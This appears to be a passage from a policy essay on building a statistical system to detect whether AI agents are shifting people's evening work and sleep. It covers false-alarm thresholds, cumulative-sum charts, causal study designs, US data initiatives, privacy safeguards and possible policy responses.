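The raw panel shows a rise of 4.6 points and the corrected one a rise of 2.8. The difference comes entirely from correcting the mix of jobs, because subtracting the 1.5-point gap corrects the level in both years equally and doesn't affect the change. In practice, the correction would need to account for more than occupation, including whether people work from home. In 2025, 35 percent of employed Americans did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and a panel of people who use office software would probably include too many of them.

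The main assumption is that the remaining gap stays the same. It might not, if the volunteers are people who like new technology and so take up agents sooner than others in the same job. An analyst could also assume that the panel overstates evening work by a constant proportion, in which case the estimate for 2027 is

14.3 × 10 / 11.5 ≈ 12.4 percent

instead of 12.8. One year of overlap can't show which assumption is better.

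The 2027 diaries will provide a weak check. The American survey's threshold for detecting a change in this share is about two points, so a smaller drift in the panel's bias could go unnoticed. Several years of overlap would help, but asking some diary respondents to share their phone or watch records for the same day would help more. Analysts could then see how often the phone logged a late check that the respondent had forgotten by the time they filled in the diary the next morning, and how often respondents worked with the phone in another room.

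## How a monitoring system could work

A calibrated phone panel could show within weeks that more people are working after 9 p.m. Somebody would still have to decide whether the rise is large enough to matter, whether AI agents caused it, and what to do about it. The rules for those decisions are best set before the data arrive. A full system would record a baseline, watch a few fast indicators, check any alarm with a representative survey, test whether AI is the cause, and pass the result to people who can act on it. Nobody seems to run such a system for daily time use yet, though parts of one exist for jobs.

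### Recording a baseline

The baseline has to cover at least a full year, because people's days differ between seasons. Several years are better, because habits were already changing before AI agents arrived. If socialising keeps declining at the same pace as it has since 2015, the average time people spend on it will fall by another three minutes a day by 2030, and anyone who compares 2030 with a single earlier year may blame agents for the drop.

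Agents are already spreading, so part of the baseline will have to come from old records. Many watches and phones keep years of history. People who join a research panel in 2027 could share their sleep records from 2024, which would show how each person slept before using an agent. These records have the usual weaknesses of watch data, but diaries can't be filled in years later, because people can't recall an ordinary day from that long ago.

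### False alarms and thresholds

Suppose analysts test 20 independent indicators at the 5 percent level when nothing in people's lives has changed. Each test has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Five indicators reported separately for men, women, parents and office workers make 20 tests. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. Real indicators overlap, because people who work late also tend to go to bed late, and this lowers the chance somewhat. Repeating the tests raises it. Testing all 20 every month means 240 tests a year and about 12 false alarms. Unless the analysts set their rules beforehand, they can pick whichever false alarm fits their theory.

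One remedy is to make each test stricter. With 20 tests in a round, lowering the false-alarm rate of each from 5 percent to 0.25 percent brings the chance of any false alarm down to just under 5 percent. A measured change must then exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the ordinary test would detect a true change 80 percent of the time, the stricter one detects it only 41 percent of the time. For average sleep in the American Time Use Survey, the minimum detectable change rises from 8 minutes to 11, and detecting an 8-minute change again would take nearly twice as many diaries.

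Judging each month separately also wastes information, because six slightly high months in a row mean more than any one of them. A cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds them up:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

Here zₜ is the month's distance above the baseline in standard errors, and k is an allowance for noise, usually half the size of the shift that analysts want to detect. Analysts raise an alarm when C exceeds a limit, h. Since C can't fall below zero, a run of low months can't cancel out a later rise.

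In an invented example, 10 percent of people normally work after 9 p.m., the monthly standard error is one percentage point, k is 0.5 and h is 4.

| Month | Share working after 9 p.m. | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.4% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 11.2% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 10.8% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 11.6% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 11.9% | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 11.3% | 1.3 | 4.2 |

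No single month differs significantly from the baseline, but the sum passes 4 in the eighth.

With these settings, one indicator produces a false alarm about once every 28 years, and the chart detects a lasting rise of one standard error after eight months on average. A test that judges each month separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 25 months to detect the same rise. Raising h to 5 cuts false alarms to about one every 78 years but delays detection to ten months. With 20 independent indicators, it reduces false alarms from one every 17 months to one nearly every four years.

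The chart relies on a correct baseline. If evening work was already rising, C will eventually pass any limit whether or not people use agents, so analysts have to subtract the expected trend and the seasonal pattern before calculating C.

### Confirming an alarm

A software update or a change in who uses the app could also trigger an alarm in an app panel. A representative survey can rule out most of these explanations. If the corrected panel showed evening work rising from 10 to 12.8 percent, a survey would need about 3,000 diaries from before the rise and 3,000 from after to have an 80 percent chance of confirming it. This assumes the design effect of 1.5 used earlier. The American survey costs roughly $1,000 per diary, so the second batch would cost about $3 million. The first batch would have to exist already, and the second should come from the same months of the year.

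With 20 indicators and the first threshold, h, set at 4, needless surveys would cost about $2 million a year. Raising h to 5 would cut this to under $1 million but delay detection of real changes by two months. Either sum is modest for a country the size of the United States, so it seems better to keep the first threshold fairly low and use the survey to filter out false alarms.

A fluke in the panel is unlikely to recur in a separate sample. If each stage has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, both give a false alarm only 0.25 percent of the time, the same as the strict single test. A real change that each stage detects 80 percent of the time passes both 64 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the strict test. The two-stage test does better because it uses more data. The second survey would be of little use if the government needed a year to commission it, so the contract and questionnaire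 should be ready beforehand.

### Testing whether AI is the cause

A confirmed rise shows that people's evenings have changed but not why. Economists face the same problem with productivity. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the recent pickup in American productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, even though the pickup and the spread overlap in time.

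Randomised access gives the clearest answer. Researchers offer a free agent to people chosen by lot and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Suppose an agent costs each user 20 minutes of sleep. Early on, perhaps 70 percent of people with the offer use one and 10 percent of the others do, so average sleep differs by

(0.70 − 0.10) × 20 = 12 minutes.

Once nearly everyone has an agent, the shares might be 95 and 80 percent, and the difference would shrink to 3 minutes. Detecting it would take 16 times as many people. Users' colleagues and partners may also change their hours, which would make the comparison group even less useful.

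A staggered-rollout study uses the order in which people get a technology. Suppose an employer gives AI agents to some offices this year and the rest next year, and the agents add 10 minutes of evening work in an office's first year and 20 in its second.

| Extra evening work | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early offices | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Late offices | 0 minutes | 10 minutes |

In the first year, comparing the early and late offices gives the right answer, 10 minutes. In the second year, evening work grows by 10 minutes in both groups. An analyst who uses the early offices as the comparison group would conclude that agents had no effect on the late ones. Only offices still waiting for agents are a sound comparison group, and none are left once the second year begins. The employer may also have started with its busiest offices, unless it chose the order at random.

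The difference-in-differences studies of AI so far mostly compare occupations by exposure. Suppose agent use rises from nothing to 80 percent in the more exposed half of occupations and 70 percent in the less exposed half, and each user works 20 minutes more in the evening. The average worker then works 15 minutes more, but the two halves differ by only

(0.80 − 0.70) × 20 = 2 minutes.

Dividing by the 10-point gap in use recovers the 20 minutes, but it also multiplies any unrelated difference between the occupations by ten, and such differences are likely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) points out that firms may adopt AI while they are expanding or restructuring, either of which could change working hours even without AI.

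All three designs need people with different access to AI, so they work best in the next few years. After that, researchers could still randomise features, such as whether an agent holds its questions until morning, or compare the same person's nights with and without an agent running. These tests measure something that a company or a regulator could change, but they can't measure the effect of AI as a whole.

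### What exists in late 2026

Almost all the American plans concern jobs. The main exception is the set of AI questions that the American Time Use Survey is due to add in January 2027. These questions would cover time at home as well as at work.

In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI workforce hub. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reported in April that the department expected to open it in "the coming months" and that it would include company data that had never been public. According to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026), by August the department had signed data-sharing memorandums with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and others, and acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling had promised to publish the findings. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners but describes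 the hub in the future tense, and the department does not seem to have published any findings yet. Anthropic, which publishes some of the most detailed usage data, is not on the list. The hub's stated aims cover skills, demand for jobs, productivity and workers' experience, but not time at home.

Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 30 April. It would let AI companies and their large customers voluntarily send the Labor Department totals showing how people use AI, by type of task, place and age group. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, but would still be available sooner than time-diary data. A company's first submission could cover the previous two years, which would provide part of a baseline. The totals would include personal use of chatbots, but the bill doesn't call for data on hours of work, time at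 home or even the time of day.

The public database could not attribute figures to any one company, so if a large provider joined and late-night coding appeared to jump, outsiders couldn't tell whether people had changed their habits. The bill went to a Senate committee, with no sign of further action since. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index based on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. AI companies already count these tokens. The index would convert their counts to a common unit, sort them by industry and region, and combine them with surveys of firms and workers. Token counts would quickly show where AI use is growing, but they reveal little about how people spend their time, because an agent can process millions of tokens while its user sleeps. The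 plan leaves household time to a later stage, when the American Time Use Survey would also measure the time that AI saves.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants to add three monthly questions about AI at work to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households. A longer annual set would cover time saved, with agents counted separately from chatbots. It would also cover whether people use AI outside their jobs, but not for how long. The foundation also wants AI questions in a federal study that will follow a group of young people for decades from 2027, which would show how the same people's lives change as they take up AI. That study's questionnaire is already in testing, and it isn't clear whether any of these suggestions have been accepted.

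The foundation would have states add occupation and hours to the wage records that nearly all employers already file, instead of asking employers more survey questions. Those records would be far larger than any survey. Because employers file them quarterly, the records could show that programmers work longer than before, but not that they work at 9 p.m.

### Who should run it

| | Statistical agency | Independent research panel | Mandatory reporting by AI companies |
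|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months to years | Weeks | Days to weeks, unless the law adds a delay |
| Coverage | The whole population, at work and at home | Volunteers, but with sleep, work and AI use for the same person | All users of the companies covered, but only their use of AI |
| Independence | Independent of companies, less so of government | Depends on who supplies the money and data | Weak without outside audits |
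| Cost | About $1,000 per diary | $720,000 a year to pay 3,000 people $20 a month, plus staff | Low for the public, since companies pay |
| Privacy | Legal confidentiality, limited detail | Consent, but very detailed records | Little real consent, so only totals should leave the company |

A statistical agency has the best sample and the most stable definitions, but its independence is not guaranteed. In 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, accusing her without evidence of rigging data. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau, to replace her in August 2026. Sonderling told Axios that many people no longer trust the bureau, though he blamed an earlier revision of the jobs figures. An alarm about AI and evening work would be politically awkward for any administration that promotes AI, so officials whom the administration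 can fire should not decide whether to announce one.

Outside researchers can publish without government approval. In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab opened a free platform of AI economic indicators. One of its dashboards, produced in partnership with the research arm of the payroll company ADP, tracks employment by age and AI exposure (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators*, 2026). A similar panel could track how people spend their days, but a project built on a company's records depends on that company continuing to share them.

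Another weakness of voluntary reporting is that firms with the most sensitive effects on their workers may decline to take part, as the *Policy Backgrounder* from the Conference Board, a business research group, warns. Mandatory reporting would fix that, provided the law also set common definitions. EIG (2026), a policy research group, calls for standardised usage data from the large AI companies. The one notable bill on mandatory reporting, described in Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025), would make major companies and federal agencies report layoffs, hiring and other job changes linked to AI, but it would not make AI companies report when people use their products.

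Combining these arrangements looks better than relying on any one of them. A research panel could watch the fast indicators and test possible causes, while the statistical agency kept the baseline data and ran the confirming survey. AI companies would have to supply only a few standard totals, such as how many users give an agent instructions in each hour of the day. Neither a company withdrawing its data nor a government dismissing an official could then suppress a warning.

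### Is it intrusive to monitor daily life?

A record of someone's day shows when they sleep, when the house is empty, who they spend the night with and whether they work while claiming to be ill. Employers, insurers, the police and former partners could all misuse it. People may also behave differently if they think somebody is watching, which would harm them and spoil the data. People could reasonably question whether learning that average bedtimes have moved by ten minutes justifies building such a record.

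Aggregation is the usual first response to privacy concerns, because a monitoring system requires only the number of people who work late, not their identities. But totals can still reveal what individuals do. For example, one table might show that 40 households in a village run agents after midnight, while an otherwise identical table that leaves out one house shows 39. Anyone who compares the two can tell that the omitted household runs agents after midnight.

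Statisticians can prevent this by adding a small random number to each count. Suppose this typically changes a count by three people. In a national sample of 3,000, that moves a share by 0.1 percentage points, much less than the sampling error of about 0.7. In a village of 40 people, it moves the share by 7.5 points, which makes the figure useless.

Consent works well for a research panel, whose members can see what they share and can leave, but badly for usage records, because few people read the terms of an AI product. A person who consents also exposes the rest of their household. If Ellen shares her phone log and diary, researchers also learn when her husband and son were home. Studies of couples therefore need agreement from both partners.

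The third protection is to limit how the data can be used. The Warner–Budd bill would ban companies from submitting personal data, and it would stop federal agencies from drawing adverse conclusions about companies that don't take part. The people described in the data need similar protection, such as a ban on passing any record to an employer, an insurer or the police.

These answers are convincing for national totals but weaker for records that link one person's agent use, sleep and diary. Researchers need those linked records to establish cause. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* mentions giving researchers secure access to individual federal records under privacy rules, and a linked panel would need at least that much protection. The panel should also be small, voluntary and temporary, with a fixed date for deleting the raw data. AI companies will hold detailed records of people's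 evenings in any case, and without some public monitoring they may be the only ones who know how their products affect people.

### Who acts on the result

The people who judge whether an alarm is real should not also decide how to respond. Researchers could publish their findings and the uncertainty in them, and the system's rules could then require a named body, such as the Labor Department, to respond within a fixed time.

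The evidence required depends on the response. A confirmed change is enough to publish a finding. A limit on late work could be justified whether or not AI caused the rise, because late work tires people in either case. A rule on the design of AI agents needs evidence that the design matters. On job losses, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about their pace and size is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

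France has had a "right to disconnect" from work since 2017, and Australia gave employees a similar right in 2024. It's unclear whether these laws cover a question from an AI agent that the employee started, since no manager sent it. Employers tend to object that limits on hours are inflexible, and some employees would agree, including some parents who choose to finish their work in the evening. But the history of night work supports limits, because people who want to stop working may be unable to while their colleagues or competitors carry on.

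Product defaults are a milder option. By default, an agent could hold non-urgent questions until morning. People who want to answer at night could change the setting, and a company could test it on randomly chosen users before applying it to everyone. AI companies may resist because an agent that waits for answers finishes later, which makes the product look slower. A company that adopted the default alone could lose customers to one that didn't, which is an argument for a common rule, but a rule written for the agents of 2026 could be out of date within a year.
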